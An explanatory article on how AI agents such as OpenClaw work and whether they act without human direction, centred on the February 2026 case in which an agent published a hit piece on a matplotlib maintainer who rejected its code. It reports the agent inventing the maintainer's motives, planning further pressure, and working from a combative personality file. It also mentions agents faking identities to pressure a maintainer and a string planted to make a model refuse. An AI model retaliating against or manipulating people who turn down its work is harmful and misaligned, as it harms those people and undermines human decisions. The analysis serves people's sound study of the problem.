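# Whether AI agents can attack reputations and manipulate people without human direction

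## AI agents and the meaning of acting without human direction

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, writing a file, sending an email or publishing a page. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next question, an agent keeps going until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots, which pursue open-ended goals with limited human oversight. The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, but most definitions share this core.

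Agents mostly do ordinary office and programming work, but in 2026 some were also involved in disputes with people. In February, a maintainer (a person who reviews and accepts changes to an open-source software project) rejected an agent's code, and a post attacking the maintainer by name then appeared on the agent's site. In July, agents in a British government test created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

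In one sense, no AI agent acts on its own, because an operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, picks the model, installs the software, gives it the passwords, and writes the instructions or leaves the default ones in place. A particular act is directed if a person ordered it, or saw and approved it before the agent carried it out. Otherwise the act is undirected, even if a person set the agent's task and character.

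### How an agent works

OpenClaw is a convenient agent to examine because it is free, many people have used it since early 2026, and its documentation is public. It runs on the user's machine and connects a language model to messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord, so the user can message the agent as they would a contact.

The operator begins by choosing a model. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces more text. The surrounding software lets it keep information between sessions and act outside the conversation, neither of which it can do alone.

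The agent's instructions sit in a folder of plain-text files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md holds a profile of the user, and SOUL.md sets the persona, boundaries and tone. When a session starts, the software copies these files into the model's prompt. Memory works the same way. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent relies on a file of long-term notes and a set of daily logs, and it can recall last week only if it wrote something down in an earlier session.

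Tools let a model act by producing text. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command. OpenClaw runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model then writes its next request. An agent with access to a command line and a blog account can publish an article in the same way that it renames a file.

The last part is the clock, which by default woke the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how the software then sends the model a standing prompt to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code, which the software suppresses. Otherwise the agent can act, for example by answering an email or running a script. Operators and agents can also schedule jobs for set times.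 Later versions made this heartbeat part of a general system of scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, with a "Proactive check" that still runs every half hour by default.

While the operator is asleep, a timer can start a turn in which the model reads that somebody has rejected its work and sends a reply. Somebody may still have directed that reply, since the checklist might contain the line "if they reject it, publish the draft".

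The agent is allowed to edit SOUL.md, its personality file. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to have opinions and to disagree. It ends with "This file is yours to evolve," and also asks the agent to tell the user about any change. An edit in one session becomes an instruction in every later one, so the agent's personality can change gradually without any person choosing the result.

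An edited file is weak evidence of drift, though. OpenClaw's guide to the personality file, SOUL.md, includes a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file. If the file describes a sharp-tongued agent, the operator may have written it, the agent may have written it at the operator's request, or the agent may have edited it unprompted. The finished file looks the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the edit history or the session transcripts, which are full records of the agent's instructions, messages and actions. OpenClaw stores the transcripts on the machine that runs it, so the operator usually has them.

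OpenClaw's stock instructions discourage unrequested public actions. An earlier version of the personality file, still in OpenClaw's documentation, instructed the agent to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and to ask when in doubt. The current *AGENTS.md template* lists public actions that the user did not request under the heading "Ask first". Because these instructions are only text in a prompt, a model can fail to follow them, and the operator or the agent can delete them. Still, an agent with the stock files that attacks somebody in public, unasked, is acting against its instructions, so an obvious thing to check is exactly what its files contained on the day of the attack.

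Such agents can publish on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents laid out much like Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post by sending commands to the site, many of them on a half-hourly cycle. The site's rules allow only agents to post, but people also post through agents or pose as them.

### Reputation attacks and social manipulation

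A reputation attack means publishing damaging claims about a named person to harm or pressure them. Social manipulation means using deception, pressure or false identities to change what a person does.

Suppose a volunteer reviewer keeps rejecting an agent's submissions. If the agent publishes an article calling the reviewer corrupt, that is a reputation attack. It works by changing what other people think of the reviewer, so it can do harm even if the reviewer never reads it. If the agent instead opens three accounts under invented names and sends the reviewer a friendly note from each, asking them to accept the submissions, that is social manipulation. It targets the reviewer's decision and leaves their reputation intact. The two can overlap, as when an agent threatens to publish an attack unless the reviewer accepts the submissions.

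### Five grades of human involvement

Take an invented case. Ingrid runs an agent that submits records to a volunteer database of bird sightings. Pavel, who reviews submissions, rejects a batch of them. The next morning the agent's blog carries a post claiming that Pavel blocks other people's records to protect a reputation built on doubtful sightings. The post is word for word the same in each of these histories:

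1. Ingrid wrote it and put it up under the agent's name.
2. Ingrid told the agent to write something that would make Pavel look bad, and to publish it.
3. The agent drafted the post unasked and showed it to Ingrid, who read it and replied "fine, go ahead".
4. Months earlier, Ingrid had written in the personality file that the agent never backs down and always hits back at gatekeepers. Ingrid gave no order about Pavel and was asleep when the post went up.
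5. Ingrid had asked only for help in getting sightings into the database. The agent's own reasoning settled on Pavel as the obstacle, or its own edits had turned a mild personality file into a combative one, and the post followed.

If Ingrid wrote the post, she was posing as an agent, and the agent did not act. If she ordered or approved the post, the agent acted under her direction. If she gave the agent only a character or a task, it acted without direction, though an operator who writes "always hits back" has contributed much more to the post than one who asks for help with bird records.

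It is not always clear whether an agent acted without human direction. An order such as "deal with Pavel" falls somewhere between ordering an attack and setting a general tone. Human approval may also mean little. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) worry about "rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and an operator who has approved forty requests probably won't read the forty-first carefully. No task is perfectly neutral either, since even a stock personality file influences an agent slightly. Shapira and colleagues note that the company that supplies the model shapes an agent's behaviour through training, and the owner shapes it through instruction files and permissions.

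### How published scales of autonomy compare

Scales of machine autonomy are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels that engineers use for self-driving cars are another such scale. Lassiter and Bent sort the scales for AI agents by whether they measure the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent.

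Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, which here means someone who steers the work throughout. At higher levels the user becomes, in order, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer, who can only watch and, if necessary, hit an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, since a developer can make a very able agent stop and ask before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds on a similar distinction and grades how much independent action an organisation is willing to answer for.

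These scales measure how much a person takes part while the agent works, not whose idea the work was. If Ingrid orders the attack, the agent may then plan, write and publish it without further help. That would put the agent near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, even though Ingrid directed the attack.

The closest match to the five grades comes from work on open-source software. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, distinguish a human who uses AI as an aid, AI-generated work that a human reviews and submits, a semi-autonomous agent whose final submission a human controls, and an autonomous agent that acts "without meaningful per-action human approval". They place the matplotlib agent in the autonomous category. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sort real incidents into only two bands, low and high autonomy. The high band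 includes both users who approve what the agent proposes and users who only observe.

| What Ingrid did | Status of the act | Feng and colleagues | Manita and Amari | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the post, posing as the agent | A person's own act | Off the scale | At most, AI-assisted human | Off the scale |
| Ordered the post | Directed | Any level | Depends on who controls submission | Low or high |
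| Read and approved it | Directed | Approver | Semi-autonomous | High |
| Set a combative character | Undirected | Approver or observer | Autonomous | High |
| Set a neutral task | Undirected | Approver or observer | Autonomous | High |

The bottom two rows are the same on every scale, so none of the scales can distinguish an agent that someone set up to be combative from one that nobody set up that way. A count of "high-autonomy" incidents includes acts that a person approved, so it cannot serve as a count of undirected acts.

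Different scales can also give the same agent different ratings. The six levels in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) depend partly on whether an agent can judge when to hand control back to a human. Shapira and colleagues rated their OpenClaw agents at level 2 on this scale, which is fairly low, because the agents could send emails and run commands alone but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their ability. Such an agent still has a lot of freedom if it is left running overnight without approvals, even though it has little judgement about when to stop.

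### Ability, tendency and occurrence

The sentence "AI agents attack people on their own" can mean that agents are able to do this, that they tend to do it at some rate under some conditions, or that an agent did it in a particular case.

Ability is the easiest to establish. One clear demonstration is enough, however artificial the setting, and even an attack on command proves that an agent can write and publish one. Shapira and colleagues say explicitly that their study is of this kind. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make agents misbehave, to show that weaknesses exist rather than estimate how often they appear. Tests of how much help an agent needs also measure ability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent alone and then adding human involvement until it succeeds, which would show what the agent can do unaided but not what it is inclined to do.

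To measure a tendency, a study needs to find how often the harm occurs over many runs, in conditions close to ordinary use and with nobody asking for it. The study also needs to vary the model and the personality file to find out which of them drives the result. It must account for test awareness, a model's belief (right or wrong) that it is being tested, since this belief may change its behaviour. Shapira and colleagues offer one observation on the general inclination to act unprompted, which suggests passivity. Their agents had heartbeats and scheduled jobs available but very rarely used them to pursue goals, and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when the owner of one had told it to act autonomously. This observation covers six agents on two models early in 2026, so it is limited evidence about later systems, but it does count against the idea that a persistent agent left alone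 will naturally start scheming.

Even if each agent rarely launches an attack, attacks can still happen regularly because there are so many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent launches an undirected attack once in a million days of running. Moltbook alone listed about 207,000 human-verified agents in June 2026. If that many ran continuously, there would be an attack roughly every five days, but a laboratory that watched one such agent for a thousand days would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none. Conversely, an experiment that provokes attacks in a third of its runs is weak evidence about ordinary use until we know how often ordinary agents meet that kind of provocation.

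General results about models can only make it more or less plausible that an agent acted without human direction in a particular case. A spiteful post proves little by itself, because a person could have written it. The evidence that matters is the agent's transcript, the edit history of its files, the log of what started each turn, and any message in which a person ordered or approved the act. Public records seldom contain these. Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases by the role that people actually held at the moment of failure. They could distinguish only two broad bands of autonomy, because incident reports rarely document consistently whether a system needed human approval or ran in the background.

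## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month and maintained by volunteers. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, was the target of a reputation attack in February 2026. He described it in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, that share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The other main sources are the agent's own posts and a later statement by its anonymous operator. All of these sources come from parties to the dispute. Outsiders can check only what happened in public, mostly on GitHub, the site where matplotlib and many other projects keep their code and discuss changes to it.

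The agent ran on OpenClaw, called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. On the account's profile page, *MJ Rathbun (crabby rathbun)*, the agent described its mission as finding small bugs in scientific software and contributing code to fix them. The page has nothing about AI rights or quarrels with maintainers.

### From the pull request to the apology

On 10 February the agent opened pull request 31132, which proposed replacing a function with a faster equivalent in three of matplotlib's files. The function joins lists of numbers as the columns of a table. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post from the next day, attributed the speedup to how the numbers are arranged in memory. The old function interleaves the lists element by element, while the replacement copies each list whole and then swaps rows and columns without moving any data. The agent reported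 that the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36%.

Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code. He commented that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, according to its own website, and that the issue was meant for human contributors (the comment is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026)). Matplotlib requires new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. The issue was also labelled "Good first issue", which the project uses for easy tasks that teach newcomers how to contribute. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, written it up and run the benchmarks, which took longer than making the change would have, and he had left the change itself for a beginner.

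Published accounts differ by a day on when he closed it. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, gives Wednesday 11 February, while Longterm Wiki gives either the 10th or the 11th. Time zones probably explain the difference. The Shamblog places the attack eight hours into a stretch of activity that began on Tuesday evening, so in the early hours of Wednesday.

The agent replied with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then commented on the closed pull request with a link to the post (Willison, *12th February 2026*, 2026). Longterm Wiki puts the gap between the closing and the attack at 30 to 40 minutes, but the wiki is machine-generated and contains errors. For example, its *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), which preserves a copy of the agent's apology, has a summary that wrongly describes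 the apology as advice on drawing charts. Still, the agent's own account also points to a quick response, since it wrote that the whole affair, from submitting the code to "a full-on public battle", had taken two hours.

That line opens *Two Hours of War*, which reads like a report on a finished job. Under the heading "Counterattack" the agent recorded that it had written a "scathing" post, published it, linked to it from the pull request and "made it a permanent public record". It also noted problems along the way, such as getting the first link wrong and having to delete the comment and post it again. These details fit an agent working through its tools, but they don't show what prompted it to act, since an agent carrying out an order would run into the same problems.

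Shambaugh replied in the thread that such attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was so new. In a third post, also dated 11 February, the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line". It now gave the correct reason for the closing, called its response "personal and unfair", and promised to read project policies before contributing. The apology doesn't specify which claims about Shambaugh were wrong. Longterm Wiki says the original attack was later removed or renamed, but The Shamblog treats it as still online after the apology, and Shambaugh, who writes that blog, had more reason to check.

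On 12 February Shambaugh published his first account, and the story spread. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reported that the maintainers locked the thread. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about it. When asked whether it was human, it replied that it was an AI assistant running on OpenClaw, but it declined a request for its personality file. Shambaugh knows of no second attack by the agent.

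### What the agent wrote about Shambaugh

The research behind the post was simple and used only public information. Rathbun listed the commands in *Two Hours of War*, under the comment "Research the target". One fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, and another searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib. The agent also looked beyond GitHub. According to Longterm Wiki, the post mentioned his personal blog and hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. Shambaugh says the agent used this material to argue that he was "better than this".

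The agent used what it found in the search to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. He had contributed at least seven performance improvements to matplotlib, including a 25% speedup, but had closed a pull request from an AI that offered a 36% speedup. Shambaugh had rejected the request because of who was submitting it and what the task was for, so the size of the speedup was irrelevant.

The agent's post was right that nobody had reviewed the code and that the contributor's identity decided the outcome. A reader who believes projects should judge code only by its quality could fairly object to that without mentioning Shambaugh's character. But the agent presented a project rule as one man's prejudice. It wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and treated the teaching purpose of the task as a pretext.

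The agent invented motives for Shambaugh. It wrote that the pull request had threatened him and gave him an inner monologue in quotation marks, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?", though he had said nothing of the kind. The agent introduced this passage as what it thought had happened, so a careful reader could take it for speculation, but a few lines later it dropped the hedge and called his reaction "insecurity, plain and simple". It also wrote that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post presented other made-up details as fact.

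The history of the task also counts against the theory that Shambaugh feared competition. He would hardly have found a new speed improvement, measured it, written instructions and offered it to strangers if he wanted to keep such work for himself. Later discussion among the maintainers undercut the claim that matplotlib had lost a valuable improvement. Shambaugh reports that they decided the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

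The attack ended with an appeal to "evaluate code on its merits" and accept contributions from humans and AI alike. The next steps listed in the second post were more pointed. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued, and document further incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". The post therefore served to penalize the rejection and raise the prospect of further penalties.

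Shambaugh called this "an autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", the supply chain being the software that other software depends on. "Influence operation" is accurate, since the agent was trying to change a decision by damaging the person who had made it. Shambaugh also linked the post to blackmail, which the AI company Anthropic had provoked from models in artificial tests. The post was not much like blackmail, because a blackmailer offers to keep a secret in return for compliance, and this agent had no secret and published first.

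### The operator's statement

The operator came forward anonymously around 17 February, six days after the attack, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement, as The Shamblog reports it, the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the attack.

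The agent's task was to be an "autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs, fixed them and opened pull requests. The operator also had it set up scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its name and responding to issues. It was told to blog frequently about its dealings on GitHub because the operator preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. So by the time Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent already had a routine that would detect his comment and a blog where it regularly wrote about such exchanges. Longterm Wiki counts 26 posts between 8 and 12 February.

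The operator claims to have given the agent very little guidance day to day, mostly in messages of five to ten words such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator says they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Under OpenClaw's default instructions, an agent should ask before taking public actions that nobody requested, but this operator, by their own account, kept telling the agent to stop asking. If the operator's statement is true, nobody ordered the attack, but the operator had removed the step at which somebody might have stopped it.

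In the central denial, the operator writes that they did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and did not review the post before it went up, but between those two statements is the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that line is a confession, but a "not" is almost certainly missing, because the statements around it are denials, "or how to respond" is the natural wording after a negative, and the literal sense contradicts the messages the operator had just quoted. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* treats the whole passage as a denial. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has the same wording, but its extract carries the same sign-off as Shambaugh's and may be a copy of it, so it doesn't help establish who dropped the word.

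Restoring the "not" clarifies what the operator meant to claim, but not whether the claim is true. The statement is weakest on what happened after the attack. The operator admits that the agent sent messages about the negative feedback its blog link had drawn, and claims to have replied only "you should act more professional". The agent gave a slightly different account in a comment quoted on The Shamblog, writing that its operator had told it after the incident to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) on arguing. The comment confuses the agent with its operator, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it much. Either way, the operator knew that something had gone wrong and left the agent running for six days. Shambaugh points out that the operator never explains this in the statement.

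The apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), by 21 February the agent's profile said it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator was deleting the machines it had run on. The transcripts were lost with those machines unless the operator kept copies.

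### The personality file

The statement came with the agent's SOUL.md file. The agent had published the same text, except for the last few lines, in a farewell post about its configuration. The operator couldn't say when two of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have been using a different version on 11 February.

OpenClaw's default file opens with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". Rathbun's version keeps the part about not being a chatbot but follows it with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The default's advice to have opinions has become "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging and "commit to a take". An agent with these lines in every prompt starts from the assumption that it is eminent and right, which leaves it poorly prepared to accept a rejection.

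The line that most closely matches the attack is headed "Don't stand down". It tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. The file doesn't explain how to tell bullying from an ordinary refusal. The attached condition, "If you're right, you're right!", is no restraint either, because the agent had a benchmark that seemed to prove it right. Another line recommends calling things out, with "charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating". A third tells the agent to champion free speech and the First Amendment, which has no obvious relevance to fixing bugs but could help justify a denunciation.

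A short section headed "The Only Real Rule" counters these. It reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The agent kept to the second part by using only public material, but on any ordinary reading it broke the first, which was the one explicit limit on how it should treat people. That limit is four words long and has no examples, and a model that has classed a rejection as discrimination can class its reply as legitimate pushback. The last sentence permits everything the two prohibitions don't cover. The earlier stock file's advice to be careful with anything public is missing.

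However, the file didn't dictate the agent's behaviour. Its instructions also make brevity "mandatory" and call for a single sentence whenever that is enough, but the agent wrote a 1,100-word post about a closed pull request and then a second post about the first.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get around its safety training, and he found none in it. He quotes another blogger, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". It is tame compared with a jailbreak, but it is noticeably more belligerent than the file OpenClaw supplies, which is the more useful comparison for judging how much the setup contributed. Whether the operator or the agent wrote the belligerent lines bears on whether anyone directed the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds that someone did at one in five.

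### How readers divided, and what the attack achieved

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, though he didn't publish a count. He noticed that support for the agent generally appeared where somebody had linked directly to its blog, and less where people had read his account or the full GitHub thread. The reactions in the thread fit this pattern. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent's comment with the link drew 245 thumbs down, 7 thumbs up and 59 laughing faces. But people who follow a software project's discussions are more likely to sympathise with its maintainers, so having more context may not explain the whole difference.

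People could also side with the agent over the closing of its pull request without believing that Shambaugh was insecure or prejudiced, as the agent had set out to persuade them. In the blog post *Misaligned PRs*, Matt wrote that he would probably have accepted the original code, but he still counted the episode among stories of misaligned AI. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the maintainers had brought on the drama by rejecting the contributor when they could have rejected the code on technical grounds.

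Other readers doubted that the agent had acted without human direction. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to an earlier entry on the agent's blog, a template with blanks for the day's topic and the "key insight". Gizmodo concluded that somebody had directed the agent to produce overheated posts, and that a careless person was to blame. The operator's later statement confirmed that the agent had a standing order to blog, but that is very different from an order to attack a maintainer.

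The attack failed to get the agent's code into matplotlib. The pull request stayed closed, and the agent backed down within about a day. The damage to Shambaugh was also limited, though he had to spend hours that day writing a reply. He describes himself as unusually well prepared. He knew at once that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him in person. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had the time and skill to publish his own account before the agent's became widely accepted. A target without those advantages might have been harmed much more, though we can't tell how much more from one case.

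Shambaugh also worried about how other AI systems would interpret the post, such as a chatbot that an employer asked to vet him. The closest thing to a test came when the technology site Ars Technica, without the agent's involvement, covered the story using quotations he had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and The Shamblog records that the site's senior AI reporter apologised.

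Shambaugh then asked several chatbots to research the incident, and they often stopped partway through. He attributed this to their safety filters. Two of his readers suggested that Anthropic's Claude, at least, stopped because people had covered the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes that model refuse to continue.

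## Whether anyone ordered the matplotlib attack

In his first post about the attack, on 12 February, Scott Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". He based this mainly on how people use OpenClaw, which is to start an agent, leave it running and check on it a week later. He had more information after the operator came forward, and in his last Shamblog post about the attack he gave three explanations and estimated the odds of each. These correspond to the degrees of human involvement in the bird-records example, where Ingrid's agent attacks a reviewer.

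| Shambaugh's explanation | Matching version of Ingrid's story | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, on a combative personality file that the operator wrote | Ingrid set a combative character | 75%, together with the next row |
| The agent acted alone, on a file that its own edits had made combative | Ingrid set a neutral task and the agent's edits did the rest | (included above) |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | Ingrid ordered the post, or read and approved it | 20% |
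| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or got it from a chatbot | Ingrid wrote the post, posing as the agent | 5% |

Shambaugh doesn't divide the 75% between its two versions, and he thinks the truth is probably somewhere between them. He thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines of the personality file, the agent changed or added others, and nobody specifically ordered the attack. In this account, when the reaction went viral, the operator was too interested in the experiment to switch the agent off.

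These estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target. He lists evidence under each heading but doesn't show how he got from it to the numbers. He also grouped the possibilities differently in his second post on The Shamblog, where he put an operator who orders an attack together with one who writes into the personality file that the agent should retaliate against anyone who crosses it. In the final list, he counts an operator who wrote a combative file in the 75%. The two groupings don't directly conflict, because the published file has no line as blunt as "retaliate", but the choice matters to anyone who quotes the figure. If a file written by the operator accounted for half of the 75%, someone who counted that as a human's doing would put the chance of a human cause at over 60%, even if they agreed with Shambaugh about everything that happened.

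### Signs that an agent wrote the post

The best data come from GitHub, which records the time of everything an account does in public. After Shambaugh asked for help, a reader named Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to collect these records, and Shambaugh published a fuller version online. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for one continuous 59-hour block from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The pull request, the attack and the apology all happened during that block, and the attack came eight hours in.

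Nobody works at an even pace for 59 hours, so software was running the account. Shambaugh called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that a person wasn't typing each comment, but it doesn't show whether somebody typed one instruction. An operator can message an agent at any point in a 59-hour run, as Shambaugh later acknowledged. A person could also run a real coding agent and add a single post of their own, and the record would look much the same.

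The operator's location isn't public, so the time of the attack doesn't show whether the operator was likely to have been asleep, which might have helped establish whether anyone ordered it. Shambaugh found a few clues to the location and chose not to share them. He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent spent so much of its time replying to them.

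He also argues that the posts came too fast for a person. The only published estimate of the gap between the rejection and the attack is 30 to 40 minutes. Writing 1,100 words in that time requires about 28 to 37 words a minute, which a decent typist can manage, so typing speed alone doesn't rule out a person. But whoever wrote the post had also searched through Shambaugh's contributions and personal site, and a second post of about a thousand words followed soon after. Doing all of that by hand within two hours would have taken a person extraordinary effort.

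The prose supports the same conclusion. Shambaugh lists features typical of machine writing in the agent's posts, including dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and a uniformly grave tone. The operator's later statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the statement uses the curly ones that word processors insert, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a separate program and pasted it in. So the operator probably didn't write the attack in the same way as the statement.

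None of this rules out a person who asked a chatbot for the text and then posted it, which Shambaugh includes in his 5%. In his second post, he wrote that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their websites, while an OpenClaw agent would carry them out. Those refusals are weak evidence against a chatbot as the source because, as a commenter who signs as "ag" argued, nobody would have asked for a manipulative hit piece. They would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, which a chatbot has little reason to refuse. A stronger argument against an impostor is that the account already had a working agent attached to it, which had a blog and regularly posted through GitHub's command-line tool. Shambaugh's main evidence for an impostor is that no such attack had happened before, along with an early estimate that people posing as agents produced over half of the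 activity on Moltbook, a different site.

### An illustrative update

A Bayes' rule calculation with invented numbers helps show how much this evidence can establish. Suppose someone starts with a 60% belief that the attack was undirected, 30% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 10% that a person was posing as the agent. They then learn about the round-the-clock activity and the quick, machine-like prose. Suppose the chance of seeing this evidence is 90% if an agent wrote the post, with or without an order, and 10% if a person was posing as the agent.

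Multiplying each starting chance by its likelihood gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.01. These add up to 0.82, and dividing each by that total gives about 66%, 33% and 1%.

The impostor explanation is now almost ruled out. The undirected explanation is still twice as likely as the directed one, as it was at the start, because evidence that is equally likely under both can't change the ratio between them. Another week of GitHub records wouldn't change it either.

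The 1% estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of 0.1. If the impostor was someone who ran a real coding agent and inserted a post written by a chatbot, 0.5 might be a fairer likelihood, which would raise the final figure to about 6%, close to Shambaugh's own. It would also be a mistake to update separately on the speed, the style and the hours, because all three are evidence of the same thing, that a machine produced the text.

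Shambaugh's 75% against 20% is a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. Getting there from 2 to 1 requires further evidence that is about twice as likely if nobody ordered the attack as if somebody did.

### Signs for and against an order

The agent's apology is the most promising evidence that nobody ordered the attack. Shambaugh argues that a troll would have had the agent attack again rather than apologise. This argument has some force, since someone who wanted a fight had an audience and a tireless agent, yet let the matter drop within about a day. However, the operator admits telling the agent to "act more professional" after hearing about the bad reaction. If that message produced the apology, the apology shows only that the operator wanted the quarrel to end. Someone who had ordered the attack and then become frightened might have sent the same message.

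Shambaugh also infers that no operator was around to remove the attack, because it stayed online after the apology. This is hard to reconcile with the operator's own account, in which the agent reported the negative feedback and the operator replied. An operator who was paying some attention but didn't care would also have left the post up.

He counts the operator's six-day silence as a sign that the attack wasn't an accident the operator regretted, but on the other side of his list he counts the eventual statement as a sign that the operator wasn't trying to hide. The silence does little to show whether the operator was careless or guilty, because either kind had much the same reasons to keep quiet while thousands of strangers were angry and to stay anonymous afterwards.

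Somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN one to two hours after the story took off on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and its price went through a pump-and-dump, in which early holders push up a price and sell to latecomers. An operator who planned this would have had a motive to stage the attack. But anyone who had read the story by then could have had the same idea, and Shambaugh thinks opportunists are the likelier explanation. He adds that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, which weakens the case for a publicity stunt. The operator could still have ordered the attack out of irritation, and "ag" thinks the operator wanted to punish a maintainer who had failed to appreciate the program.

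The operator denies ordering the attack, but someone who had ordered it would very likely deny it too. The operator also admits some unflattering things, such as telling the agent to respond without asking, but these amount to carelessness, and someone accused of arranging an attack might be happy to admit to carelessness instead.

Together, these clues slightly favour an undirected attack, mostly because of the apology, but they don't clearly double the odds. The agent's setup could justify more confidence. It had scheduled checks, a standing order to blog and a combative personality file, and an agent like that is much more likely to attack someone unprompted than one with the stock files. But except for the blog posts, nearly all of this evidence comes from the operator.

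### Who wrote the combative lines

Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator may have written the lines in the agent's file that made it hostile. Shambaugh's evidence for this is mostly the spelling. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person typing quickly, since language models rarely make such mistakes unless asked. The file also tells the agent to inform the user of any change, so the operator should have known about any edits the agent made. The operator also had a reason to play down their own role.

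But the stock file invites the agent to edit it, and many of the other lines read like machine prose. The operator couldn't date two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In the extracts that the blogger Theahura reproduces in *Tech Things*, the operator presents the file as its "current state" and says MJ Rathbun evolved it over time.

These two sets of evidence conflict over the free-speech line. Its misspelling, "ammendment", is one of the clearest signs of human writing in the document, but the line is also one of the two that the operator can't account for. The operator may have written it and forgotten, or written a first version that the agent later expanded. Either way, the line is a poor example of an agent drifting without human involvement.

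The operator's account of Moltbook is also unclear. Shambaugh understood that the agent had spent time there early on, where it could have picked up new attitudes. But in the passage that Theahura quotes, the operator says they didn't connect it to Moltbook "in the beginning". The two accounts are consistent if the agent was connected a little later, or if the operator meant to type "did" instead of "didn't". A typo would make better sense of the "although" that introduces the remark. A dated list of edits would clear this up.

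### The sceptics' case

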